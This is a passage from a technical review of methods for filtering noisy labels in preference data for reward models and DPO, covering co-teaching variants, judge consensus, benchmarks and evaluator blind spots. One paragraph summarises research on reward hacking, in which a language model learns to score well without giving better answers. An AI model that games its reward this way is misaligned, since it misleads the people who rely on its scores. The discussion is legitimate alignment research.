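| Correlation between errors | Drop if either contradicts: correct labels lost | Drop if either contradicts: wrong labels kept | Drop only if both contradict: correct labels lost | Drop only if both contradict: wrong labels kept |
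|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 614 | 2 | 16 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 465 | 18 | 165 | 52 |
| 1 (same as one evaluator) | 315 | 35 | 315 | 35 |

A second evaluator protects correct labels only if the filter requires both evaluators to contradict a label before dropping it. That rule reduces the number of correct labels lost from 315 to 16 when the evaluators' errors are independent, but only to 165 when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Dropping a label when either evaluator contradicts it gives the cleanest data, but with independent errors it loses almost twice as many correct labels as using a single evaluator.

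Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence for preference pairs than for photos. Two networks that both misclassify a CIFAR-100 photo may choose different wrong classes, and their disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. A preference pair has only one wrong verdict, so two evaluators that are both wrong always agree.

### Keeping the networks apart, or pushing them together

To stop the networks from converging, Yu and colleagues borrowed a rule from Decoupling, a 2017 method by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz. Decoupling updates the two networks only on examples where their predictions differ. Because the rule ignores the given label, it singles out neither corrections nor wrong labels for removal. In Han and colleagues' tests, Decoupling reached only 51.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong. It also fails where a second model would be most useful, on mistakes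 the two networks share. If both mistake airplanes over the sea for ships, their predictions match, so neither trains on those photos, whatever their labels.

Yu and colleagues' own method, Co-teaching+, first sets aside the examples on which the two networks agree. Each network then picks small-loss examples from the remainder for the other to train on. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Co-teaching+ reached 41.2 percent accuracy when half the labels were randomly wrong, compared with 37.1 percent for plain co-teaching. With 45 percent pair noise, it was slightly less accurate than plain co-teaching, at 26.5 percent against 27.4 percent.

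Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, took the opposite approach. Their method, JoCoR, trains both networks on a single loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × (A's loss + B's loss) + λ × (difference between A's and B's predictions)

It keeps the examples with the smallest total and updates both networks on them. An example is likely to be kept if both networks predict its given label and their probabilities are close. The reasoning is that two different models are unlikely to agree on a wrong label. The next table gives the accuracies from Wei and colleagues' comparison. In the rows marked "similar classes", half of the classes have 40 percent of their labels changed to a similar class. Clothing1M has real labelling errors.

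| Dataset and noise | Ordinary | Decoupling | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 69.2% | 69.3% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 42.7% | 40.2% | 71.3% | 57.1% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, similar classes | 69.4% | 68.7% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 17.0% | 15.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | 27.3% | 26.1% | 28.4% | 33.6% | 32.7% |
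| Clothing1M | 64.7% | 67.3% | 68.5% | 58.8% | 69.8% |

JoCoR ranks first in five of the six rows, while Co-teaching+ scores 6 points below ordinary training on Clothing1M. Wei and colleagues say Co-teaching+ does poorly at very high noise rates because it selects by loss from the few examples the networks disagree on, which leaves very little data to train on.

These results don't show that agreement finds blind spots, because five of the six tests change labels by class and so contain few blind spots. Wei and colleagues also tested JoCoR without the agreement term. Its accuracy was then about the same as co-teaching's, with the same decline later in training. They conclude that the term makes it harder for the networks to memorise wrong labels. That helps against scattered errors, but probably not against an error that both networks learn easily. JoCoR's advantage on real errors is also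 smaller than it appears in the table, because ordinary training reached 67.2 percent on Clothing1M at its best epoch, compared with 70.3 percent for JoCoR.

Two networks may stay different for longer if they learn in different ways. *Asymmetric Co-teaching with Multi-view Consensus for Noisy Label Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains network A to choose a single class and network B to score every class separately, so that B can list several plausible ones. A label counts as clean for A if it appears on B's list, even when A predicts something else, so a label that corrects a confident mistake by A can be kept. But if A's prediction is also on the list, the method replaces the label with that prediction in B's training data, and the correction reaches only A. The idea doesn't transfer directly to preference pairs, because there are only two possible verdicts and a list of two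 would always contain the given label.

Another option is to train the models on different data. Hsu and colleagues split 70,000 photos of retinas into two halves, trained one model on each half to spot signs of glaucoma, and used each model to check the labels of the other half, so neither could have memorised the labels it was checking. A glaucoma specialist then regraded 1,277 of the most doubtful photos without seeing the original labels, and agreed with the models rather than the original graders more than 85 percent of the time.

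That strongly supports this kind of check, but the models were much weaker on the rarer class. On a separate set graded by three specialists, they correctly classified about 90 percent of the photos that needed no referral but only about 44 percent of those that did. A filter that kept only the labels the models agreed with would probably have removed many correct referrals. Hsu and colleagues avoided this by ranking the two classes separately and keeping them in their original proportions. Splitting the data still can't fix errors that the graders make consistently, because both halves contain them.

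Outside knowledge about which labels to trust can make up for some of this. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, adapted co-teaching to tell real changes in the night sky, such as supernovae, from image artefacts. They inserted simulated supernovae into telescope images and labelled all other detections as artefacts, knowing that some were real. The mislabelled examples were therefore the ones they wanted to find. The method treats the two classes differently because only the artefact labels are unreliable, and it performed well even when many of the detections labelled as artefacts were real. Two networks can't learn which labels to trust by checking each other, so for preference data someone would have to supply pairs with known answers.

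### The assumption behind co-training

Co-teaching takes its idea of two learners from co-training, an older method for data with few labels. In co-training, the learners use different features of the same example, such as a web page's text and its links. Each learner labels the examples it is confident about, and the other trains on those labels. Co-teaching gives both networks the same photo, so they lack the main difference between co-training's learners.

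In *Co-Training and Expansion*, Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004) analyse when a few correct labels can spread through a whole dataset this way. They assume that a learner may be unsure about many pages but is never wrong when it is confident, so every label it passes on is correct. They also need an expansion condition, similar to the one in the theory of self-training, so that each round of confident labels reaches new examples.

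If the first assumption fails, the exchange can spread mistakes as easily as correct labels. Suppose the text learner confidently labels every long page as official. It passes some wrong labels to the link learner, which can't tell them from the right ones. The link learner may then associate certain links with official pages and mislabel other pages that have them. The two learners now agree, but only because one learned the mistake from the other. Using different features doesn't prevent this if each learner is trained on the other's confident labels as if they were true.

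A self-labelling filter also assumes that confident labels are correct, but real evaluators, such as Zhu and colleagues' reward model, are sometimes confidently wrong. Co-teaching is somewhat safer because the networks only select examples, and the labels come from outside. A confidently wrong network still filters out examples that would correct its partner, and may pass on wrong labels that match its mistake, but it doesn't create new labels.

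### Several reward models

Developers often combine several reward models into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, in which a language model learns to score well without giving better answers. But they don't eliminate it, because the reward models share some of their errors. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining worked better than ones whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Co-teaching has the same problem, since two networks that differ only in their initial random weights soon become similar as they train.

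The measurements of reward models described earlier also suggest that their errors overlap. All five models that Fein and colleagues tested scored wrong answers higher when those answers expressed no doubt, so a vote among the five would probably share that bias. On pairs where style and preference conflict, four of the five models in *BiasReducer* were wrong 64 to 80 percent of the time. Two models that are each wrong on at least 64 percent of the same set of pairs must both be wrong on at least 28 percent of them.

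Wang and colleagues averaged the margins of ten reward models, but all ten were trained on the same dataset, so they aren't independent checks. Averaging removes differences between training runs and leaves whatever the models all learned from the data. A vote among reward models from different developers, as in one of the methods Yeh and Li benchmark, should do better, unless the developers' datasets share the same biases.

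### Consensus among judges

Some recent filters accept training data only when several judges agree. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three copies of one language model, Qwen3-8B, with different instructions. Each copy scores answers from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looks for flaws and can lower each score by at most 0.15. An answer becomes a good example if all three scores are at least 7 and a bad example if all three are at most 4, provided the scores are also close together. The filter discards all other answers. It kept 1,871 of 54,236 answers written by Mistral-7B, or 3.45 percent.

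The small dataset worked well for general instructions. After training on it, Mistral-7B scored 7.50 out of 10 on MT-Bench, up from 7.41. It scored 7.18 when trained on the same number of answers selected by the helpfulness judge alone. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, which had no part in the filtering, also preferred the resulting answers to those from several other training methods. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell slightly, from 7.85 to 7.80.

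Mistral's score on mathematics fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness judge may have penalised long derivations, and that the data contained little mathematics. Some other training methods also lowered the mathematics score, so the filter may not be the only cause. If their first explanation is right, letting every judge veto an answer means that a bias in any one of them can remove good examples.

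Yao and colleagues also replaced the judges with models from other families. The selected answers overlapped with the original selection by 71 percent with Llama-3.1-70B and by 75 percent with GPT-4o-mini. Rewording the original judges' instructions gave 85 percent, so changing the model altered the selection only somewhat more than changing the wording did. Chance would give about 4 percent. The judges may agree because they are right or because they share a bias, and there are no human labels for the full set of answers to settle the question. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can inherit factual or stylistic biases that the judges share.

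Because the judges write the labels themselves, this is a self-labelling filter with several evaluators. In the 10,000-pair example, a single self-labelling evaluator adds 350 confident mistakes to the training data. Requiring two evaluators to agree reduces that to about 18 if their errors are independent, or 184 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Three copies of the same model probably make strongly correlated errors, although their different instructions should reduce the correlation somewhat.

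*Fault-Tolerant Preference Alignment via Multi-Agent Verification* (2026) proposes a more flexible rule for existing preference data. Separate verifiers check each item for factuality, safety, ethics and trustworthiness, and the item is kept if at least k of the n verifiers approve. According to the paper's analysis, this can reduce the share of corrupted data exponentially under mild assumptions, but it also discards some good data. In tests with Qwen2-7B, the rule made the trained model less likely to refuse harmless requests and more robust to noisy data, but stricter thresholds reduced factual coverage on some datasets.

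Requiring more verifiers to approve an item keeps out more bad items but also rejects more good ones. Suppose there are four verifiers, and each makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. If three must approve, about 0.4 percent of bad items and 95 percent of good ones get in. If all four must approve, about 0.01 percent of bad items and 66 percent of good ones do. If the verifiers are specialised, however, only the one that checks facts may detect a factual error, and with a threshold of three, the item could still get in if the other three approve it.

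The exponential improvement also depends on the verifiers making different mistakes. If all of them are wrong on the same 2 percent of pairs, adding more verifiers can't reduce that share. Every verifier rejects the correct label on those pairs, so the filter excludes it at any threshold.

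## Experiments that filter preference data and retrain

The most direct way to measure a filter's effect is to train one model on the filtered pairs and another on all of them, then compare the two. Several teams have done this with preference data, and they disagree about which pairs to keep. They used different filters, models and grading methods. The grading method matters a lot here because a grader can make the same mistakes as the filter.

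### A filter that knows the right answers

Gao and colleagues tested a confidence filter under nearly ideal conditions. They trained a large reward model on human preferences as the gold reward model. A smaller language model wrote pairs of answers for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying to requests for help. The gold reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers deliberately added errors to the labels. They then trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO and used the gold reward model to count how often the smaller model's new answers beat its old ones.

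The errors came in three kinds. Random flips reversed each label with the same probability. "Stochastic" noise made errors more likely when the two scores were close. For a pair with a gold margin of m, the probability of a wrong label was σ(−m/γ), where γ sets the amount of noise. Gaussian noise added a random number to each answer's score before the two were compared, which also mostly affects close pairs.

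With a threshold of 0.8, the filter removed more than half of the pairs. The trained model still improved under stochastic and Gaussian noise, on both tasks and at every noise rate, but not under random flips. A threshold of 0.99 made results worse in every setting because so little data was left.

The selection formula predicts this. On the summaries, a γ of 0.9 makes 20 percent of the labels wrong. The error rate is 50 percent for a pair with a margin of 0, 18 percent at the 0.8 threshold (a margin of 1.39) and 3 percent at a margin of 3, so dropping pairs with small margins mostly removes unreliable labels. Random flips affect all margins equally, and Gao and colleagues found that under them the noise rate after filtering was the same at every threshold.

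The experiment can't measure the harm a blind spot would do, because the gold reward model both supplies the filter's confidence and defines the right answer, so the filter has no blind spots. Gaussian noise is supposed to represent an imperfect reward model of human preferences, but it gives each answer an independent error. A real reward model that favours length would mislabel two tip questions with long wrong answers, whereas under this noise they would be no more likely than any other two pairs to get the same wrong label.

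The study shows that filtering can help most when the noise rate is above 40 percent. In that range, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points, compared with less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30 percent.

### Training on the labels that reward models reject

To study labels that contradict an evaluator, Wang and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF training pairs by the average margin of their ten reward models, split the list into ten equal groups, and trained a new reward model on each group. The lowest groups contain the labels that conflict most strongly with the ten models' scores, and a small-loss filter would drop these labels.

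New models trained on either of the two lowest groups did worse than guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two groups were right about half the time, and those trained on the remaining groups did much better. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in the two lowest groups and retrained, accuracy rose substantially.

The same thing could happen even if many of the rejected labels were right. Suppose the ten models prefer long answers, and the longer answer wins in 70 percent of the validation pairs. The lowest groups would then consist mainly of pairs in which the annotator chose the short answer. A model trained only on those pairs would learn to prefer short answers and score about 30 percent on the validation set, even if every label it trained on was correct. Reversing the labels would make them match the ten models' predictions, so a model trained on them would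 copy the ten models.

GPT-4's labels give a rough independent check. They matched the original labels on 96 percent of the 500 validation pairs with the highest margins and on 16 percent of the 500 with the lowest. If GPT-4 were always right, dropping the 500 lowest-margin pairs would remove 418 wrong labels and 82 right ones. That's a good trade for most purposes, though we don't know whether the 82 have anything in common, or how often GPT-4 makes the same mistakes as the reward models.

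Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the whole dataset, some with the original labels and some with the suspicious labels reversed or softened. They tested these models against three sets of validation labels: the original human ones, GPT-4's, and the subset on which the two agreed. The models trained on the original labels did better on the human validation labels, although their accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell. The models trained on altered labels were steadier across all three sets and better overall.

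Wang and colleagues attribute the ordinary models' advantage on human labels to overfitting, meaning that these models had learned the annotators' errors. That is plausible, given how often crowd workers disagree. But the validation scores also fit another explanation, that the reward models and GPT-4 shared errors that the human labels corrected. In that case too, ordinary training would look better on the human labels and worse on GPT-4's.

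Results from reinforcement learning provide some further support for cleaning. Language models trained against the cleaned reward models moved away from their starting point at a steady rate, while those trained against the ordinary reward model did so rapidly and erratically late in training. GPT-4-turbo also preferred the responses of the models trained with cleaning, clearly on harmful prompts but only slightly on ordinary requests.

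### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li make the broadest comparison. In their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, they clean a dataset with each of thirteen methods, train the language model Llama3-8B on the result with DPO, and compare it with the same model trained on the uncleaned data. A reward model not used in the cleaning scores the answers. The table gives its average scores for nine of the methods.

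| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees with the label: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees with the label: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Lowest margins: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest margins: flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models disagree: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
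| All six reward models disagree: flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Most of the six disagree: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of the six disagree: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep only complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

The "remove" rows are small-loss filters, and the "flip" rows replace disputed labels with the evaluator's own. Removing beat flipping in 16 of the benchmark's 20 comparisons. This makes sense if some of the disputed labels are wrong and others are right. In the 10,000-pair example, the small-loss filter removes 665 wrong labels and 315 right ones. Flipping them all would add 315 errors to the data, each repeating a confident mistake by the evaluator. Flipping also can't fix a pair with a poor prompt or two bad answers.

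Removal by majority vote had the highest average reward on all four datasets. It also beat no cleaning in 26 of 28 combinations of dataset and algorithm when seven other training algorithms replaced DPO, and in 11 of 16 combinations of dataset and model with four other base models. This is good evidence that a small-loss filter with several evaluators can improve the average answer, at least as measured by other reward models.

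Some of the other scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that removing bad labels causes the improvement. The unanimous rule removes a pair only when all six reward models disagree with its label, so the majority rule removes all of those pairs and others. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removing the smaller set cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing the larger set raised it to 8.48. Something besides the number of bad labels must affect these scores, perhaps chance differences between training runs.

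The method in the last row of the table keeps about 6,000 prompts that cover many topics or tasks at once. It ignores the labels and doesn't judge the answers, yet it did better than no cleaning on three of the four datasets. On Anthropic-HH it used less than 4 percent of the prompts. So part of the benefit of filtering may come from better prompts or from training on less data. The benchmark doesn't include randomly chosen subsets, which would separate these explanations.

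Results also seem to depend on how noisy the labels are. Pan and colleagues found that Cleanlab flagged 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF (the same data as Anthropic-HH) but only 6 percent in UltraFeedback. Yeh and Li removed the 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of pairs with the lowest margins. Three of these four settings raised the average reward on Anthropic-HH, but all four lowered it on UltraFeedback, and removing more pairs lowered it further. This fits the earlier calculation that a small-loss filter discards relatively more good labels when the labels are good to begin with, though losing data could also explain part of the decline.

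Yeh and Li also report a "win-tie rate", which is easy to misread. GPT-4o compares the two models' answers to 200 prompts, and the rate is the share on which the cleaned model's answer is better or equally good. Two equally good models have the same number of wins and losses, so

win-tie rate = (1 + share of ties) / 2

Because ties count as wins, a cleaning method that changes nothing would score 65 percent with 30 percent ties. A model could get the same score while losing more comparisons than it wins, with 25 percent wins, 40 percent ties and 35 percent losses. On UltraFeedback, all thirteen methods scored above 50 percent, but only three raised the average reward. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal by unanimous vote scored 52.5 percent even though its reward had almost halved.

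The most important missing measurement is how many good pairs each method removed. Yeh and Li say they can't measure this because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are correct. They propose a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels. Until one exists, we can't tell from a high average reward whether a filter removed few corrections or many.

### Replacing human labels with a weak model's

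In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) got surprisingly good results from self-labelling, although it looks like the riskiest of the three filters because it removes the outside labels altogether. They trained a small model on 30 percent of a human-labelled dataset and used it to label the other 70 percent. They then trained a larger language model with DPO on the pairs with the widest margins.

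The team also tried a softer version that keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by 2σ(m) − 1, where m is the small model's margin. The weight is 0 when the two scores are equal, 0.76 at a margin of 2 and 0.99 at a margin of 5. The next table compares both versions with DPO on all the human labels. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a public reward model scored the model's answer after preference training above its answer before.

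| Model and data | All human labels | Most confident 30% of the weak model's labels | All of its labels, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| OPT-1.3B, helpfulness | 70.2% | 70.1% | 72.7% |
| OPT-1.3B, both | 71.9% | 67.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 65.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 58.5% | 58.7% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 72.7% | 71.3% | 75.2% |

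Afzali and colleagues say that the confident subset leads to "substantially better performance" than full human annotation. In this table, the subset does better in only three of the six comparisons, one of them by 0.2 points, and the averages are 68.5 and 68.0 percent. With a single run per setting, the two are effectively tied. The weighted version does better, averaging 72.3 percent.

Even a tie is surprising, because the small models disagreed with the human labels on 31 to 37 percent of the pairs. Random errors in the human labels could explain much of that disagreement. If 25 percent of the human labels were wrong at random, a small model that agreed with 64 percent of them would be right about 78 percent of the time. (Its agreement rate would be 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.25 = 0.64.) Its labels would then be slightly more accurate than the human labels, and its confident labels would be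 more accurate still.

However, the human labels in this calculation contain only random noise, while the small model's labels probably contain systematic noise. Weighting by confidence doesn't protect against systematic noise, because a confident mistake with a margin of 5 has almost full weight, and the human label that might have contradicted it is no longer in the data.

### Easy pairs or hard pairs

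The sharpest disagreement in this literature is about pairs on which the evaluator has a high loss. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend dropping them. Their method, Selective DPO, is a small-loss filter that works as follows:

1. Split the preference data randomly in half and train a reference model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each reference model to calculate the loss on every pair in the half it did not see.
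3. Repeat this with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss and train the final model on them, from easiest to hardest.

Training on the easier half of the UltraFeedback pairs raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 12.5 to 28.9 percent for Mistral-7B and from 15.5 to 25.3 percent for Llama-3-8B. The improvement of 9 to 16 percent given in the abstract is in percentage points.

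Gao, Li and colleagues think most of the hard pairs are too difficult for the model to learn from, rather than mislabeled. When they reversed the labels on the hardest 40 percent of a small, carefully curated dataset, training on those pairs still made the model worse. On UltraFeedback, reversing the labels that conflicted with a separate reward model's scores raised the two win rates by only 0.6 and 0.4 points.

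Wang and colleagues found that flipping helped, but they flipped only labels that their models rejected. The hardest 40 percent of a good dataset, by contrast, must include many pairs on which the reference models agree with the label but are unsure, since otherwise the models would be wrong on 40 percent of the data. Flipping changes the share of wrong labels in a group from w to 1 − w, so it reduces errors only when more than half the labels are wrong. Its failure here suggests that at least half of the labels on the hard pairs were right, or that many of the pairs had no clear answer.

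The best share of pairs to keep also grew with model size. In tests with three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the curated dataset, it rose from 64 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for the 14-billion-parameter one. If the hard pairs were simply mislabelled, a larger model shouldn't benefit from more of them. So some of the pairs the filter drops for a small model are probably ones a larger model could learn from. These percentages come from curves fitted to scores from a single reward model, so they may not carry over exactly to other data.

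Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead recommend keeping the pairs with the lowest margins, which they argue have the largest effect on training. They calculate each pair's margin with a chat model that someone else had already trained with DPO, and keep the lowest 10 percent. Their theory mostly concerns pairs with margins close to zero and treats negative margins as undesirable. But according to a footnote, they rank by the signed margin, so the first pairs they keep are the ones where the label contradicts the evaluator most strongly, which a small-loss filter would discard first.

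They trained reward models on each selection and tested them on RewardBench. They also trained language models with DPO and used GPT-4o to judge their answers. For comparison, they included a random 10 percent and the 10 percent that Selective DPO would keep.

| Dataset and test | All pairs | Lowest-margin 10% | Selective DPO's 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, reward model accuracy | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
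| Skywork, reward model accuracy | 78.1% | 75.9% | 73.1% | 71.9% |
| UltraFeedback, reward model accuracy | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% |
| RLHFlow, reward model accuracy | 75.6% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| SHP, language model win rate | 16.5% | 16.7% | 16.0% | 15.5% |
| Skywork, language model win rate | 17.5% | 19.4% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| UltraFeedback, language model win rate | 16.8% | 19.5% | 15.7% | 17.5% |
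| RLHFlow, language model win rate | 17.9% | 19.4% | 17.8% | 18.1% |

The random column is a reason to be careful about all of these studies. In three of the four datasets, a language model trained on a random tenth of the pairs had a higher win rate than one trained on all of them. (When the judge's scores are adjusted for length, this is true of only one dataset.) So a filter that beats the full dataset hasn't necessarily found the bad labels, because a random sample sometimes beats the full dataset too. The hard pairs do beat the random ones in every row, which is better evidence that the choice of pairs matters.

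The comparison is unfair to Selective DPO, which normally keeps half of UltraFeedback rather than a tenth. Gao, Li and colleagues had already found that keeping only the very easiest pairs hurts performance. A tenth of the data may be too little when the model can already predict most of the labels in it.

### What would reconcile the two

A preference pair can have a high loss for at least four reasons: the label is wrong, the two answers are about equally good, the pair is too difficult for the model being trained, or the evaluator is mistaken. Selective DPO drops high-loss pairs whatever the reason, while Qi and colleagues keep them. Which approach works better depends on how common each reason is, and that depends on how good the evaluator is.

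Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the tenth of the labels with the lowest margins, and the models scored 71 to 76 percent on RewardBench. If most of those labels had been wrong, the models should have learned to prefer worse answers and scored below 50 percent. So most of the labels were probably right. If the evaluator disagrees with more than a tenth of all the labels, as most evaluators do, it disagrees with every label in the lowest-margin tenth and was therefore probably wrong about most of them.

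On Anthropic's data, their reward model trained on the lowest-margin tenth scored 70.5 percent, close to the 71.1 percent it reached with all the data. Wang and colleagues ran almost the same experiment with HH-RLHF, and the model trained on their lowest tenth did worse than guessing. Different test sets may explain some of the gap, but the evaluators also differed. Wang and colleagues averaged ten reward models trained on the same labels they were evaluating. A label that still gets a low margin after that training is more likely to be wrong than one that gets a low margin from a separate chat model.

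Afzali and colleagues provide a reason to suspect that DPO models make poor evaluators. Among their small labelling models, ordinary reward models agreed with 63 to 69 percent of the human labels. Models trained with DPO, which judged answers by how likely they were to write them, agreed with only 51 to 56 percent. If an evaluator is wrong on 40 percent of the pairs and the labels are wrong on a random 25 percent, then by the earlier formula two thirds of the labels that contradict the evaluator are right. Dropping the contradicting labels would be a bad idea, and training on them could work quite well. The chat model that Qi and colleagues used is much larger than these small models, so its error rate may well be lower.

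Differences in evaluator accuracy and label noise would account for a good part of the dispute. If the evaluator is accurate on a dataset and the labels are noisy, the high-loss pairs are mostly bad labels and near-ties, and dropping them helps. If the evaluator is weak or the labels are good, the high-loss pairs include many labels that correct the evaluator's mistakes. The size of the trained model and the share of data kept also matter, for the reasons Gao, Li and colleagues give. Both they and Qi and colleagues used UltraFeedback, so the labels alone can't explain the difference between their results.

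Qi and colleagues also report accuracy on the separate parts of RewardBench, which gives a small hint about blind spots. On the part with the trickiest conversations, training on the lowest-margin pairs beat training on all pairs for three of the four datasets. With Skywork's data, accuracy rose from 68.9 to 77.9 percent on that part but fell from 83.5 to 61.4 percent on reasoning. Labels that contradict an evaluator may therefore help a new model handle cases that evaluators get wrong, while making it much less accurate on others.

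A better test, which none of these teams ran, would train separate copies of the same model on equal numbers of easy, hard or random pairs, all with checkable answers. The experimenters could then divide the hard pairs into those with wrong labels and those that correct the evaluator, and add each group back separately.

### When the grader makes the filter's mistakes

Suppose a filter removes every label that prefers the short correct answer to a tip question. A model trained on the remaining data gives long wrong answers to such questions but improves slightly on everything else. We test it on 100 prompts, including 5 tip questions. Compared with a model trained on the unfiltered data, it does worse on those 5, better on 3 others and equally well on the remaining 92.

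A grader that checks the arithmetic counts 3 wins and 5 losses for the filtered model. If the grader shares the evaluator's preference for long answers, it counts 8 wins and no losses. The shared bias makes the damage look like an improvement, and the more corrections the filter removed, the better the filtered model looks. More test prompts wouldn't help, because the grader would make the same mistake on those too.

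The graders in these experiments have different degrees of independence from the filters and labels they are grading:

| Study | What selected the pairs | What graded the result | Possible shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A gold reward model | The same gold reward model | All of them |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models | Human labels and GPT-4 models | GPT-4 may share the reward models' biases |
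| Yeh and Li | GPT-4o, reward models and simpler rules | GPT-4o and three reward models | GPT-4o cleans and grades; one grader comes from the developer of a voting model |
| Afzali and colleagues | A small model trained on human labels | Public reward models | One grader learned from data that other models had filtered |
| Gao, Li and colleagues | Models trained on the dataset's own labels | GPT-4 models and a reward model | GPT-4 wrote the UltraFeedback labels |
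| Qi and colleagues | A chat model trained with DPO | RewardBench's labels and GPT-4o | Few on RewardBench; unknown for GPT-4o |

The grader in the Afzali row is from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. If filtering its training data removed corrections to a common bias, the grader could have the same bias as the models it scores.

UltraFeedback has a related problem because GPT-4 wrote its labels. A filter that keeps the most predictable pairs keeps the clearest examples of GPT-4's preferences, so a model trained on them should do well with a GPT-4 judge, whether or not people would agree. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to produce longer answers, possibly because of a bias in the data. When AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length, the improvement shrinks from 16.4 to 12.0 points for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama. Correcting for this one known bias removes between a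 quarter and a third of the gain, and there is no similar correction for biases that nobody has noticed.

Using the same model to clean the data and grade the results doesn't always favor that model's cleaning methods. In Yeh and Li's benchmark, GPT-4o cleaned the data for two of the methods and graded all of them, but those two didn't outperform the rest. On two of the datasets, the method that used GPT-4o to remove data had a win-tie rate below 50 percent, so it lost more often than it won. Some conclusions did change with the grader. When one of the alternative reward models graded the results, no method improved on the uncleaned UltraFeedback data, including removal by majority vote.

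Filtering also tends to look better when a model does the grading than when fixed labels do. With GPT-4o as the judge, Qi and colleagues found that the selected tenth of the data had a higher win rate than the full data on all four datasets. By RewardBench's labels, however, the full data gave the more accurate reward model on three of the four. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training did best when scored against human labels, while cleaning did better against GPT-4's. Shared biases could produce this pattern, but it could also have other causes, since Qi and colleagues tested different kinds of models in the two cases, and human labels contain errors that a good model shouldn't reproduce.

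Pan and colleagues avoided most of these problems by adding known errors to the training labels and leaving the test labels alone. They used three datasets in which Cleanlab found few errors, and chose which training labels to reverse based on the content. Like a small-loss filter, their method, SelectiveRM, ignores the labels that fit worst, but it judges fit partly by comparing each label with the reward model's predictions for texts with similar meanings. It worked best when the share of labels it kept was roughly one minus the noise rate.

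On HelpSteer, ordinary training had an average squared error of 0.083 on the untouched test labels. Co-teaching reduced it to 0.080 and SelectiveRM to 0.063. This is the best evidence in this group that filtering can bring a reward model closer to unfiltered labels, even when errors depend on content. But Pan and colleagues assume that correct labels fit better with their neighbours than wrong ones do, and they warn that the method could fail when errors resemble a consistent pattern. In a blind spot, the neighbouring labels are wrong in the same way, so a correct label fits worse than the wrong ones.

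Even with perfect labels, a test can miss a blind spot if few of its prompts fall into it. If tip questions are 1 percent of requests, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses 1 percentage point of overall accuracy. In a test with 200 prompts, that is two answers, well within sampling error. A test with 200 tip questions would expose the problem, but someone first has to know that tip questions are worth testing. The pairs the filter discarded are an obvious place to look for such topics.

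## What people find when they inspect discarded and high-confidence data

A few teams have read some of the pairs their filters rejected. The samples are small, from 2 to 160 pairs, and the readers mostly seem to have been the researchers themselves. These readings are still the most direct evidence of what a filter discards.

### Inside the discard pile

Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that a majority of six reward models had voted against, and 50 that the vote had kept. The two groups differed most clearly in their prompts. Prompts in the kept pairs tended to contain a clear instruction or a specific question. Many in the rejected pairs were greetings or vague questions, and some asked for a list of product descriptions without naming any products, so the answers were generic or made up. Labeling such a pair either way teaches a model little, and removing the pair hides nothing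 about the evaluator. But some of the rejected pairs had correct labels. Yeh and Li mention this to explain why flipping labels did harm, but they don't say how many there were.

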